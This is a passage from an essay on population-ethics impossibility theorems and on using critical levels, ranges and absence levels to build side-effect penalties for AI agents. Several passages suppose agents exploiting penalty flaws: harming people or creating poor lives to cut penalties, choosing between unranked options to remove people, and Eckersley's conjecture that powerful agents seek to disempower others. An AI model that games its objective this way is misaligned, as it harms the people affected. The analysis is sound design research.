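| Population | How it compares with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 9 | | |
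| 10 people at 10, and 980 at 0.1 | at least as good | Dominance Addition |
| 990 people at 0.2 | at least as good | Inequality Aversion |
| 990 people at 0.3 | better | Egalitarian Dominance |
| 10 people at 9 | at least as good | Quality |

The last row is the first row again, so the ranking would have to place ten people at 9 above themselves. Inequality Aversion guarantees only that some number of badly-off people is large enough. The figure of 980 is the one at which equal sharing leaves total welfare unchanged, and a more egalitarian ranking would accept a smaller number. Quality might hold only for some excellent population larger than ten, but the proof works for any size. Write $m\langle x\rangle$ for $m$ people at welfare $x$, $h$ for an excellent level, $h^{+}$ for a slightly higher one and $\varepsilon$ for a very low positive level. Then for every $m$ there is a $C$ such that

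$$m\langle h\rangle \;\preceq\; m\langle h^{+}\rangle + C\langle \varepsilon\rangle \;\preceq\; (m+C)\langle 2\varepsilon\rangle \;\prec\; (m+C)\langle 3\varepsilon\rangle$$

A critical-level rule with $c = 2$ avoids the cycle by violating Dominance Addition. It assigns a value of 70 to ten people at welfare level 9. After the ten gain and the 980 newcomers arrive, the value falls to −1,782.

An incomplete ranking does not avoid the problem. In the first step of the formula, the enlarged population is at least as good as the original, but Arrhenius usually makes only the weaker claim that the original is not better. Thomas points out that, with this weaker claim, it follows that ten people at 9 are not at least as good as 990 at 0.3, which still contradicts Quality.

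Arrhenius's 1999 theorem still applies if someone rejects Dominance Addition, as the critical-level rule does, because it replaces that condition with two others. Non-Sadism is the condition that adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding any number of people with bad lives. Non-Extreme Priority is the condition that raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones makes up for one person's fall from a barely good life to a slightly bad one. The theorem also uses a version of Quality that allows for a background of unaffected people. It does not assume that the ranking is complete, or that anyone can measure how much better one life is than another.

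The proof starts with $n$ excellent lives and $B + 1$ lives at 0.3. By Non-Extreme Priority, if $B$ is large enough, it is at least as good to make $B$ of the lives at 0.3 excellent and put the remaining one slightly below zero. By Non-Sadism, it is at least as good to replace that last person with $C$ people at 0.1. By Inequality Aversion, if $C$ is large enough, it is at least as good to put everyone at 0.2, and by Egalitarian Dominance, it is better to put everyone at 0.3. The final population has $n + B + C$ people at 0.3. So, against a background of $B + 1$ people at 0.3, adding $n$ excellent lives is worse than adding $n + C - 1$ barely good ones. This holds for every $n$, which contradicts Quality.

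Arrhenius also shows that none of the conditions is redundant by giving, for each one, a rule that breaks it and satisfies the rest. Total utilitarianism breaks only Quality, and critical-level utilitarianism breaks only Non-Sadism. Ranking populations solely by their best-off person breaks only Inequality Aversion, and ranking them solely by their worst-off person breaks only Non-Extreme Priority. Ranking all populations as equally good breaks only Egalitarian Dominance.

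### Sakamoto's theorem

Norihito Sakamoto's *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* contains a similar theorem with different conditions. Sakamoto proves that a ranking which avoids both conclusions cannot also meet the following four:

- **Minimal Equity.** Sharing the same total equally never makes an outcome worse.
- **Minimal Increasing.** If everyone has the same welfare, a higher level for everyone is better.
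- **Extended Continuity.** Small changes in welfare never make the ranking jump, even in comparisons between populations of different sizes.
- **Monotonicity for the Addition of Zero Well-being.** For any population of people with good lives, large enough gains to them make up for the addition of one person at 0.

Since the ranking avoids the sadistic conclusion, adding one person at $1/k$ is at least as good as adding $m$ people at $-1/k$, and adding $m$ people at $1/k$ is at least as good as adding one at $-1/k$. As $k$ grows, all these levels approach 0, so by continuity adding one person at 0 is exactly as good as adding $m$ people at 0.

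Suppose ten people are at 9, and raising them to 10 makes up for adding one newcomer at 0. By the first stage, adding a thousand newcomers at 0 is no worse than adding one. Sharing the total of 100 equally among all 1,010 people gives each of them about 0.099, which Minimal Equity allows. By Minimal Increasing, 1,010 people at 0.1 are better still, and so better than the original ten at 9. Adding more newcomers at 0 brings the final level as close to 0 as we like, so the repugnant conclusion follows.

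Sakamoto notes that the proof does not require a complete ranking. Each step uses a comparison that one of the conditions guarantees, and transitivity links the steps. So a rule that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked must still break a condition on the list or accept one of the two conclusions.

If we give up the last condition, a ranking that avoids both conclusions exists. Sakamoto's example is

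$$V = f\Big(\sum_i g(w_i)\Big) + \Big(\prod_i \max(w_i, 0)\Big)^{1/n}$$

where $f$ and $g$ are continuous and increasing, $f$ has an upper bound, and $g$ is concave with $g(0) = 0$. The second term is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, and it drops to zero if anyone has a welfare of 0 or less. A population at 0.1 can never be worth more than the upper bound plus 0.1, however large it is, so ten people with good enough lives outrank it.

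The drawback is that adding one person at 0 can destroy most of a population's value. Let $f(x) = x/(1+|x|)$ and $g(x) = x$, chosen here for illustration. Ten people at 10 have a value of 10.99. If one person at 0 joins them, the value falls to 0.99, which is below the value of a single person alone at 1. An agent that maximised this value would gain more by removing the newcomer than by doing almost anything else. Sakamoto calls such results normatively implausible and gives the example of a galactic utopia with trillions of happy people, whose value one person at 0 could ruin.

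### Both conclusions with a critical level of 2

The plain critical-level rule leads to both conclusions in some form, and small populations are enough to show it.

| First option | Value | Second option | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 10 | 80 | 801 people at 2.1 | 80.1 |
| Add four people at 1 | −4 | Add one person at −1 | −3 |
| 10 people at 10 | 80 | 5 people at −5 and 1,151 at 2.1 | 80.1 |
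| One person at 2 | 0 | A million people at 1.9 | −100,000 |

In the first row, people barely above the critical level outweigh ten excellent lives, which philosophers call the weak repugnant conclusion. The second row shows the sadistic conclusion, a name Arrhenius coined. In the third row, the larger population ranks higher even though it includes five people with the worst possible lives.

The fourth row illustrates another of Sakamoto's results, that any number of people exactly at the critical level is better than any number slightly below it. This becomes harder to accept as $c$ rises.

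Sakamoto also proves that a ranking leads to the weak repugnant conclusion (the first row) if it satisfies utility independence, Minimal Equity and Minimal Increasing, and has a critical level for at least one population. A designer who chose a critical-level rule because it lets the agent ignore unaffected people has to accept this conclusion too.

### Testing the penalty

The following original test uses the penalty with a single absence level $a$. For a fixed baseline, this penalty ranks all outcomes, and outcomes with smaller penalties rank higher. The theorems treat a population as an anonymous list of welfare levels, but the penalty depends on which person has which level. The test therefore assumes that everyone in the baseline survives and that everyone the agent adds is a newcomer.

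The penalty satisfies the Quality condition. If everyone in the baseline rises to a welfare of 10, the penalty is zero, the lowest possible. Creating people above the absence level earns no credit, so the agent cannot offset any loss by adding 801 people at 2.1. If ten people have 10 in the baseline and the agent lowers them to 2.1, the penalty is 79 however many people it adds. The penalty therefore avoids this form of the repugnant conclusion.

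The sadistic ordering remains if $a = 2$. Adding one person at −1 brings a penalty of 3, and adding four people at 1 brings a penalty of 4. An agent that had to choose would add the person with the bad life. Dominance Addition also fails because a newcomer at 1 adds 1 to the penalty even if everyone else gains.

Inequality Aversion fails more thoroughly. Suppose ten people have 8 in the baseline. If they keep it and some newcomers have 3, there is no penalty, but if everybody has 5, the penalty is 30. This is true however many newcomers there are, because their gain from 3 to 5 does not reduce anyone's loss. Minimal Equity fails too, since giving Ada, Ben and Cy their average of 4.67 each leads to a penalty of 3.67.

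| Condition | Critical-level rule, $c = 2$ | Penalty, $a = 2$ | Penalty, $a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | holds for low levels below 2 | holds | holds |
| Egalitarian Dominance | holds | fails, because it allows ties | fails, because it allows ties |
| Inequality Aversion | holds | fails | fails |
| Dominance Addition | fails | fails | holds |
| Non-Sadism | fails | fails | holds |
| Non-Extreme Priority | holds | holds for newcomers with low levels below 2 | fails |

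In the last column, the absence level is 0, so adding people with good lives never brings a penalty and adding people with bad lives always does. The penalty then avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion, which no critical-level rule can do. The column also applies to the rule with separate levels for removals and additions, if the addition level is 0, because nobody in the test is removed from the baseline.

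This does not contradict the theorems, since the penalty breaks three of their conditions. Non-Extreme Priority fails because a newcomer at −1 adds 1 to the penalty, and no number of excellent lives can offset it. Most designers would welcome that failure, and probably the failure of Inequality Aversion too. An agent fetching medicine shouldn't make ten patients worse off to improve the lives of people it has created.

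The ties are more of a problem. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, discuss the common intuition that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. They argue that if this meant the world was equally good, adding people with barely good lives would be as good as adding the same number with excellent lives, which is surely false. The penalty has this defect. When $a = 0$, creating a thousand people at welfare 0.1 and creating a thousand at welfare 9 both incur no penalty, so the agent will choose whichever brings slightly more task reward.

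A designer could break the ties by giving a small credit for newcomers' welfare, say 0.01 for each unit. But 801 newcomers with welfare 1 would add a credit of 8.01, enough to offset the penalty for lowering Ada from 8 to 0. The credit is safer if the designer uses it only to choose between outcomes with equal penalties and equal task rewards, though such exact ties will be rare.

If the agent can also remove people, the rule with separate levels violates Non-Sadism in another way. Keeping Ada alive at −1 gives a penalty of 9, while removing her and creating Di at 10 gives a penalty of 13. In an anonymous comparison, this ranks a bad life above an excellent one. But Ada exists in the baseline and Di does not, and a penalty that did not depend on this difference would let the agent replace people.

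### Many tiny losses

A related problem remains at every absence level, and it doesn't involve births or deaths. If 8,001 people each lose 0.001, the sum of losses is 8.001, while if Ada falls from 8 to 0, the sum is 8. An agent that had to choose between these outcomes would ruin Ada's life to spare 8,001 people a loss that none of them would notice. As in the repugnant conclusion, enough trivial amounts outweigh something serious.

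Changing the shape of the penalty changes where the problem appears but doesn't solve it. If the designer squares each loss, Ada's counts as 64 and each tiny loss as 0.000001, so it takes tiny losses to just over 64 million people to outweigh hers. If the penalty ignores losses below 0.01, the tiny losses no longer count. But with a stepwise baseline, the agent could then take Ada from 8 to 0 in 1,000 steps of 0.008 without any penalty.

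A more radical solution is to let any grave loss outweigh any number of slight ones. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, studies a ranking of populations that works this way. It divides each person's welfare into two components, which he nicknames love and money, and compares total money only when total love is tied. A life barely worth living contains some money and no love, so no number of such lives can outweigh a blissful one. The ranking violates Inequality Aversion, but Thomas argues that this condition expresses egalitarianism poorly, and that several of the other theorems depend on the doubtful assumption that small steps can lead from any excellent life down to one barely worth living.

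Thomas does not defend this ranking as correct, and elsewhere in the thesis he uses risk to criticise a similar view that Parfit later held. The same argument applies to penalties. Suppose the agent can either cause many slight losses for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion risk of a grave loss. If it must always avoid the risk, slight losses will hardly ever affect its decisions, since almost every action carries some risk of grave harm. If it may take the risk to avoid enough slight losses, then a penalty based on expected losses treats the grave loss as equal to some finite number of slight ones, and a larger number will outweigh it. Accepting some trade-off of this kind seems the lesser evil for an agent that acts under uncertainty, and the designer can still choose how many slight losses outweigh a grave one.

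### Does a penalty rank outcomes at all?

One could object that these theorems are the wrong test for a penalty. They concern which populations are better, while a penalty only restrains an agent that has some other task. Since the penalty doesn't tell the agent to bring about the best world, it need not rank worlds correctly. On this view, a penalty's failure to satisfy Inequality Aversion is not an error.

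But the agent does have a complete ranking. For a given baseline, task reward minus penalty gives every outcome a number, and the agent prefers higher numbers. The theorems are results in logic, so this ranking must break one of their conditions, whatever the designer intended. The AI researcher Peter Eckersley has made a similar argument about AI objectives in general. In moral philosophy, Greaves rejects the similar objection that the theorems matter only to people who judge actions by their results. She points out that Arrhenius proved versions of the theorems for what an agent ought to choose, without mentioning which outcome is better.

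The task reward can bring back the repugnant conclusion even though the penalty gives no credit for creating people. Suppose an agent runs a settlement of ten people at welfare 9 and receives a task reward of 0.01 per inhabitant. With a penalty weight of 1 and $a = 2$, lowering the ten to 2.1 brings a penalty of 69. If this frees enough resources for 6,901 newcomers at 2.1, the extra task reward is 69.01, so the agent does it. A higher penalty weight raises the number of newcomers needed but doesn't rule out the outcome.

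Some philosophers reject the theorems' assumption that the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on what else is possible. Greaves describes theories of this type that minimise harm, defined as the gap between a person's welfare and the highest welfare they could have had in any available outcome. A penalty resembles such a theory, except that it measures the gap from a baseline. A different baseline can produce a different ranking, which may well be appropriate for a measure of side effects. But this does not avoid the theorems while the baseline stays fixed, because all the comparisons in the test used the same baseline.

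Knutsson (2024) offers a more promising defence of the penalty. He observes that most of Arrhenius's theorems rely on the assumption that higher welfare for people with good lives can make up for somebody else's misery. He considers such trades immoral, so he does not think the theorems rule out a satisfactory theory. A side-effect penalty also rules out these trades. Knutsson concludes that the best population is empty, but the penalty does not have this implication when people exist in the baseline. For example, with a removal level of −5, removing Ada, Ben and Cy gives a penalty of 29.

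Each side is right about some of the conditions. If a penalty is meant only as a restraint, the failures that come from giving no credit for gains are acceptable, because a designer can leave the pursuit of benefits to the task reward. The sadistic ordering and the weight of many tiny losses are still faults, even if nobody meant the penalty as a theory of value. In both cases, every option causes what the penalty counts as harm, and the agent uses the penalty to decide which harm is worse.

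### Do the theorems matter in practice?

Arrhenius and colleagues ask whether climate policy must wait until philosophers settle population ethics, and suggest two reasons why it may not. The first is that rival theories might recommend the same policy. Their example is investing in the education and social status of girls and women in developing countries. The people it reaches would have better lives, and some would choose to have fewer children. If it also reduced climate change enough to allow more good lives later, both total and average welfare would rise. They add that there may be no available policy that every theory favours, and that agreement is less likely for animals, whose numbers often change while their average welfare stays much the same.

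This reply helps with agents that have little influence over who exists. For example, the absence level will rarely affect the choices of an agent that schedules deliveries. The reply helps less with a powerful agent, because it searches through a very large number of plans. Even if all sensible theories agree about the usual plans, the search may find an unusual one that exploits a flaw in the penalty.

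Their second reply starts from the fact that the theorems allow populations of any size, but no real decision involves more than some maximum number of people. They suggest $10^{80}$, an estimate of the number of atoms in the universe, as a more than sufficient bound. A ranking can follow total utilitarianism up to the bound and give less and less weight to additional people beyond it. They prove that such a ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion and also meets the conditions of Arrhenius's 2000 theorem when both populations are within the bound.

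They acknowledge a weakness in this proposal. Suppose an excellent life is 100 times as good as a barely good one, and the bound is $10^{58}$ people. For any population of up to $10^{56}$ people with excellent lives, some population within the bound ranks higher even though all its lives are barely good. Most people who reject the repugnant conclusion would reject this too. Arrhenius and colleagues also note that critical-level utilitarianism violates Non-Sadism within the bound.

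The examples in this section need far fewer people. A care home with room for 100 residents could hold 81 people at 2.1, whom the critical-level rule with $c = 2$ ranks above one person at 10, but a home with room for only 50 could not. The sadistic ordering needs at most four newcomers, so no useful bound excludes it. A bound does limit the problem of tiny losses, because in a home with 100 residents, losses of less than 0.08 each cannot add up to Ada's loss of 8. For an agent whose actions affect millions of people, the bound gives almost no protection.

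Another way to play down the theorems is to say that their conditions are nearly true. In *Impossible Ethics*, Moberger (2024) compares the conditions with Newton's mechanics, which is false but works for apples falling from trees. Each condition applies to all possible populations, so it could fail in a few odd cases and still be a good guide to the rest. Moberger uses this to argue that the theorems do not discredit our moral judgements in general, which seems right. The argument is less reassuring to a designer, because an agent that optimises hard may well seek out the odd cases.

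In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and 28 other researchers published a joint statement agreeing that an approach to population ethics can be adequate even if it leads to the repugnant conclusion. Moberger notes that this amounts to rejecting the version of Arrhenius's Quality condition that includes unaffected people. Some philosophers think our intuitions fail us here because we cannot imagine very large numbers, or because we picture lives barely worth living as worse than they are. Greaves points out that all the known impossibility theorems include some condition against the repugnant conclusion or a close relative, so accepting these conclusions is a way out of every theorem.

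The penalty doesn't need this way out for its own ranking, since it gives no credit for creating people. But the statement weakens the main argument for a positive critical level, which was that it avoids the repugnant conclusion. Without that argument, a designer has less reason to set the addition level at 2 rather than 0, and at 0 the sadistic ordering disappears. The agent could then create lives barely worth living without penalty, so a designer who objects to this would need a separate restriction on creating people. None of this affects the problem of tiny losses, which arises even when the same people exist whatever the agent does.

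## Can a range of critical levels remove the incentives?

Any single critical level gives an agent a reason to add people whose welfare is above it and remove people whose welfare is below it. A critical range replaces that level with an interval. If a person's welfare lies inside the interval, the outcomes with and without that person are unranked, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. With a range from 0 to 4, the ranking no longer favours removing Cy, whose welfare is 1, or creating Di, whose welfare would be 3.

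That takes away both incentives, but it doesn't protect Cy. When two outcomes are unranked, the agent still has to act, and if it chooses by task reward, it will remove Cy for a trivial gain. A wide range also leaves many outcomes unranked in which the agent harms existing people. The calculations below for Ada, Ben, Cy and Di are original, and so is the use of ranges in a penalty.

### Bands and ranges

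Broome objected in 1992 that a single critical level is hard to identify and to justify, and Blackorby and Donaldson responded by proposing an interval of levels. The idea resembles a committee of critical-level rules, one for each level in the interval, that can only decide unanimously. Write $V_c(X)$ for the critical-level value of outcome $X$ at level $c$, and $Q$ for the interval. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, distinguish two versions that earlier writers often treated as the same:

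- **Critical-band utilitarianism** ranks $X$ as at least as good as $Y$ when $V_c(X) \ge V_c(Y)$ for every $c$ in $Q$.
- **Critical-range utilitarianism** ranks $X$ as better than $Y$ when $V_c(X) > V_c(Y)$ for every $c$ in $Q$.

The band and the range both compare populations of the same size by total welfare, because $c$ then cancels out. They differ when two outcomes tie at one end of the interval. Suppose $Q$ runs from 0 to 4 inclusive, and the agent adds Di at welfare 4. The value rises by $4 - c$, which is positive for every $c$ in $Q$ except 4, where it is zero. Under the band, adding Di is an improvement because the outcome with her is at least as good at every level and better at some. Under the range, an outcome must be better at every level to rank higher, so the tie at 4 leaves the two outcomes unranked.

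So an addition is unranked at exactly the welfare levels in the interval under a range, but never at the interval's ends under a band. The difference matters little to an agent that can only estimate welfare. Unless noted, the examples below avoid the ends, so they hold for both versions.

### What a wider range leaves unranked

Suppose outcome $X$ has $k$ more people than $Y$, and its total welfare is higher by $T$. Then

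$$V_c(X) - V_c(Y) = T - kc$$

so $X$ is better if the break-even level $T/k$ lies above the range, worse if it lies below, and unranked if it lies inside. The table compares several actions with leaving everything as it is.

| What the agent does | Single level, 2 | Range 1.5 to 2.5 | Range 0 to 4 | Range −5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes Cy, at 1 | better | better | unranked | unranked |
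| Adds Di at 3 | better | better | unranked | unranked |
| Adds Di at 5 | better | better | better | unranked |
| Adds Di at −4 | worse | worse | worse | unranked |
| Removes Ada, at 8 | worse | worse | worse | unranked |
| Harms Ben by 3 and adds two people at 2 | worse | worse | unranked | unranked |

The narrow range changes nothing here. The widest range removes every incentive to add or remove people, but under it, removing Ada or creating a terrible life no longer counts as worse.

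The last row illustrates a problem that Broome raised. If adding a person is neutral, one would expect a harm combined with a neutral addition to be bad, just as the harm is bad by itself. Under a range, the addition can instead cancel the verdict against the harm. When the harm totals $L$ and the $k$ newcomers each have welfare $w$, the break-even level is

$$w - \frac{L}{k}$$

which approaches $w$ as $k$ grows. So if $w$ is inside the range, enough newcomers make any harm unranked. With a range from 0 to 4 and newcomers at 2, the agent needs more than $L/2$ of them. It could reduce Ada, Ben and Cy to −5 each, a total loss of 29, and fifteen newcomers would be enough to leave the result unranked against the original outcome.

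Adding people can cancel benefits in the same way. A treatment that raises Ben's welfare by 3 is an improvement on its own. If it also brings two people with welfare 1 into existence, the break-even critical level is 2.5, which lies within the range, so the result is unranked.

### Thresholds

In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert and colleagues propose a more general rule. It keeps a single critical level $\alpha$ but requires a minimum difference in value before it ranks populations of different sizes. In its basic form, an outcome $X$ with $n$ people is at least as good as an outcome $Y$ with $m$ people when

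$$V_\alpha(X) - V_\alpha(Y) \ge h(|n-m|)$$

The threshold $h$ is zero for populations of equal size. It must also satisfy $h(k) + h(k') \ge h(k+k')$, because otherwise $X$ could beat $Y$ and $Y$ could beat $Z$ without $X$ beating $Z$.

If the threshold is proportional to the difference in size, $h(k) = \beta k$, the rule is the same as a critical band from $\alpha - \beta$ to $\alpha + \beta$. Moving the critical level from $\alpha$ to $c$ changes the difference in value by $-(c-\alpha)(n-m)$, so the level in the band least favourable to $X$ lowers the difference by $\beta|n-m|$. $X$ therefore does at least as well at every level in the band exactly when its lead at $\alpha$ is at least $\beta|n-m|$. The band from 0 to 4 has $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 2$.

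Bossert and colleagues also study a constant threshold, which they believe to be new. It limits how much harm newcomers can cancel. With $\alpha = 2$ and a threshold of 4 for any difference in population size, newcomers at 2 contribute nothing at the critical level. Reducing Ada, Ben and Cy to −5 therefore lowers the value by 29, however many newcomers the agent adds. The outcome is worse because 29 exceeds the threshold. Under the proportional rule, fifteen newcomers raise the threshold to 30, which is why the harm became unranked.

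The constant threshold does worse in other cases. Removing Cy raises the value by only 1, so that change is unranked, but removing five people like him raises it by 5 and counts as an improvement. The incentive to remove people therefore returns once the group is big enough, which seems a serious defect for an agent that could affect large groups. Small harms also lose some protection, since a loss of 3 to Ben together with one newcomer at 2 falls short of the threshold.

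### Thornley's objections

In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley (2022) raises six objections to theories of this kind and argues that every version faces at least three of them. Some of the objections count in favour of a range over a single level.

Suppose two lives differ only in that one has slightly less pleasure, a gumdrop's worth, and slightly more pain, a hangnail's worth. With a single critical level, the better life can be just above it and the other just below. Enough copies of the better life are then better than any population of wonderful lives, while enough copies of the other are worse than any population of awful lives. A range of critical levels from 0 to 4 avoids this, because such a small difference cannot take a life from above 4 to below 0.

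Another objection is the sadistic conclusion, which follows if the critical range lies wholly above the level at which a life is neutral for the person living it. With a range from 1 to 4, a life at 0.5 is good for that person, but adding it makes the outcome worse, and adding enough such lives is worse than adding any given population of awful ones. A range that starts at 0 avoids this. Adding good lives is always better than adding bad ones at a critical level of 0, so adding bad lives can never be better at every level in the range. But adding good lives may not be better at every level either. For example, adding four people at 1 and adding one person at −1 are unranked. This falls short of what Sakamoto's theorem requires, and the theorem applies to incomplete rankings too.

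Thornley's main objection to ranges is that they make neutrality "greedy" in Broome's sense. He adds that even lives with nothing good or bad in them can cancel real benefits and harms. Suppose the agent raises Ben's welfare from 5 to 8 and also creates someone who is never conscious and has a welfare of 0. These changes balance out at a critical level of 3. If the range runs from 0 to 4, it includes that level, so the result is unranked, although nothing bad has happened to anyone. If the range starts at −1, such lives can cancel harms too. For example, if Ben loses 3 instead, creating four such lives is enough to leave the result unranked.

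He also objects that the rankings these theories give change abruptly at implausible points. With a range from 0 to 4, for example, a large enough population at welfare level 4.1 is better than any population of excellent lives, but no population at 3.9, however large, is better than ten people at 10.

The best reply to the charge of greediness is that an unranked addition is different from one that is worth nothing. Adding zero to Ben's loss would leave it unchanged, but if a new life has a kind of value that we can't weigh precisely against his welfare, it is less surprising that we can't rank the combination. This may be a good defence of the range as an ethical theory, but it is much less convincing for a penalty, because a designer wants Ben's loss to count whatever else the agent does. Someone who thinks that the critical level is vague, as Broome does, can respond to the objection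 about abrupt changes by saying that the ends of the range are vague too.

Thornley's own proposal is that incomparability comes from the goods and bads within a life. He thinks there is often no precise rate at which a good makes up for a bad, and that this imprecision carries over to comparisons between lives and populations. He argues that his view avoids every form of sadism and the most worrying cases of repugnance and greediness. But a penalty based on it would need a range of exchange rates for every pair of goods and bads, which is much more to specify than the two ends of a range of critical levels.

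### Eckersley's case for incomplete objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions, such as software that allocates doctors' time, should not have a complete ranking as their objective. Every complete ranking of populations violates some strong moral intuition, and people disagree about which intuition to give up. He thinks it would be irresponsible for a designer to make that choice. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because people who judge one pair of outcomes at a time will express the same conflicting principles.

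His alternative is to leave some pairs unranked, and he proves that leaving just one of the conflicting conditions open is never enough. Many impossibility theorems work by constructing a cycle in which each condition requires one link:

$$x_1 \preceq x_2 \preceq \dots \preceq x_n \preceq x_1$$

At least one link is strict, so no transitive ranking can satisfy every link in the cycle. Suppose we leave only the last link open, so that $x_n$ and $x_1$ are unranked. By transitivity, the remaining links imply $x_1 \preceq x_n$, which contradicts the assumption that the two are unranked. The same argument works for any other link, since we can start the cycle anywhere, so at least two links must stay open.

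A critical range from 0 to 4 leaves exactly two open in the cycle from Arrhenius's second theorem.

| Population | Value at level 0 | Value at level 4 | Compared with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 9 | 90 | 50 | | |
| 10 people at 10, and 980 at 0.1 | 198 | −3,762 | unranked | Dominance Addition |
| 990 people at 0.2 | 198 | −3,762 | equally good | Inequality Aversion |
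| 990 people at 0.3 | 297 | −3,663 | better | Egalitarian Dominance |
| 10 people at 9 | 90 | 50 | unranked | Quality |

Eckersley counts a condition as uncertainly satisfied if the ranking leaves the order of two populations undecided instead of reversing the order the condition requires. This standard is weaker than Arrhenius's, because a ranking that leaves excellent populations unranked against barely good ones doesn't satisfy Arrhenius's Quality condition.

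He also considers objectives that assign a probability to one outcome being better than another. If $n$ conditions form a cycle, every complete ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violating each condition therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of these probabilities must be $1/n$ or more. With the four conditions in the table, a designer can't bring all four probabilities below 25%.

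Eckersley acknowledges that the hardest question is what an agent should do when its options are unranked. It could, for example, do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or treat the options as equally good, and he considers none of them ideal. Cy is safe if the agent does nothing, but an agent that chooses at random between keeping and removing him will remove him half the time.

An agent that is allowed to choose between unranked options can also reach a worse outcome in two steps. It first takes the shortcut that lowers Ben's welfare by 3 and adds two people at welfare 2. This outcome is unranked against the start. It then removes the two newcomers, and the result is unranked against the outcome of the first step. Ada and Cy are where they began, but Ben is worse off. Comparing each outcome with the start of the episode would rule out the second step, but the agent could still stop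 after the first.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He does not prove either claim. The two-step example suggests that an uncertain objective is a weak safeguard without a good rule for unranked choices.

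Training data can also hide the incompleteness. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, observe that developers usually make people choose between two answers, even if those people find the answers incomparable. They may then choose differently each time, and the system will treat this as imperfect rationality. Suppose people were equally likely to accept or reject any newcomer between 0 and 4. The usual model of such choices treats an even split as equal value, so it would rate adding someone at 1 and adding someone at 3 as equally good.

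### Ranges under risk

A different argument against ranges comes from choices under uncertainty. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) starts with a set of value functions instead of one. One option is at least as good as another when its expected value is at least as high under every function in the set.

They add a principle called Personal Good, which applies when each possible person has the same chance of existing under two options. If everyone's prospects, given that they exist, are also the same, the options are equally good. If some people's prospects are better under one option and everyone else's are the same, that option is better. Together with some basic conditions, this principle leads to an expected-value version of the critical-band rule, in which all the functions transform welfare in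 the same way and differ only in their critical levels.

The working paper's second result rules out a range of critical levels because a range conflicts with Negative Dominance, an axiom Lederman introduced in 2023. Under this axiom, one option is not better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the other. In one example of the conflict, a coin decides which of three possible people will live, and each would have a welfare of 2.

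| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option P | all three live | only the first lives |
| Option Q | the first and second live | the first and third live |

The first person is certain to live under both options, and each of the others has an even chance of living. Personal Good implies that the options are equally good. Raising the first person's welfare under option P to 2.1 if the coin lands heads makes option P better, because that person's prospects improve and nobody else's change.

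But with a range from 0 to 4, none of P's outcomes is at least as good as any of Q's. Two people can't be ranked against either three people or one, because the break-even levels are 2.1 and 2, both within the range. Negative Dominance therefore implies that P is not better, which contradicts Personal Good. To satisfy both conditions, a ranking must compare some of these populations. Lederman and colleagues prove that adding their other conditions leaves only a single critical level.

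Someone who favours a range can reject Negative Dominance. P has a higher expected value than Q by 0.05 at every critical level, and it gives one person a better prospect and nobody a worse one. That seems reason enough to choose P, whether or not we can compare the final populations. Negative Dominance is also much newer than the other conditions. For a penalty, the result is a weaker objection than the problem of unranked harms, because here the range leads the agent to choose the option that is better for the people concerned.

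### Turning a range into a penalty

An agent needs a number to subtract from its task reward, so a designer has to turn the range into one. A cautious method is to use the range for the absence level and then assume the worst. This can mean two different things. Write $\ell_i(a)$ for person $i$'s loss when the absence level is $a$. The designer can look for the worst level shared by everyone, or choose the worst level separately for each person:

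$$\max_{a \in Q} \sum_i \ell_i(a) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_i \max_{a \in Q} \ell_i(a)$$

The table uses critical levels from 0 to 4. Only the two ends need checking, because each person's loss is a convex function of the level and so is largest at one end.

| What the agent does | Level 0 | Level 4 | Worst shared level | Worst level for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms Ben down to 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
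| Harms Ben down to 2, adds Di at 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Removes Cy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds Di at 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Removes Cy, adds Di at 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Removes Ben, adds Di at 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Neither method lets a newcomer offset Ben's loss, so the problem Broome raised does not arise. Neither rewards the agent for adding or removing anyone. But the shared level makes the penalty for some combinations too small. Once the agent has added Di at 1, removing Cy brings no further penalty, and once it has removed Ben, neither does adding Di at 1.

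Adding more people lowers the penalty for removals further. Adding five people at 1 brings a penalty of 15, because the worst shared level is then 4. At that level, removing Ada, Ben and Cy adds only 5, instead of the 14 it would add if the agent had added nobody. An agent could therefore create poor lives partly to reduce the penalty for removals, if the task reward made up for the added penalty. Choosing the worst level separately for each person prevents this, because the three removals then always add 14.

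The shared level's one advantage is that it represents a possible view. If there is a single correct level, it can't be 0 for Cy and 4 for Di, even if the designer doesn't know what it is. A designer who wants the agent's estimate of harm to reflect a coherent moral theory might therefore prefer the shared level. But the penalty is meant to discourage harm, and the discount for combining removals with additions seems the greater fault.

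When the worst level is chosen for each person, removals always use the bottom of the range and additions always use the top. A range from −5 to 2 therefore gives exactly the two-level rule, with −5 for removals and 2 for additions. The range from 0 to 4 does not go low enough for removals, because the agent can harm people enough to bring their welfare below 0.

Widening the range therefore makes the penalty cover more additions and removals, whereas in a ranking it leaves fewer outcomes comparable. It also makes the penalty too cautious about new people. Raising the top of the range to 4, for example, penalizes even the creation of Di at 3.

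### Training agents to have no preference

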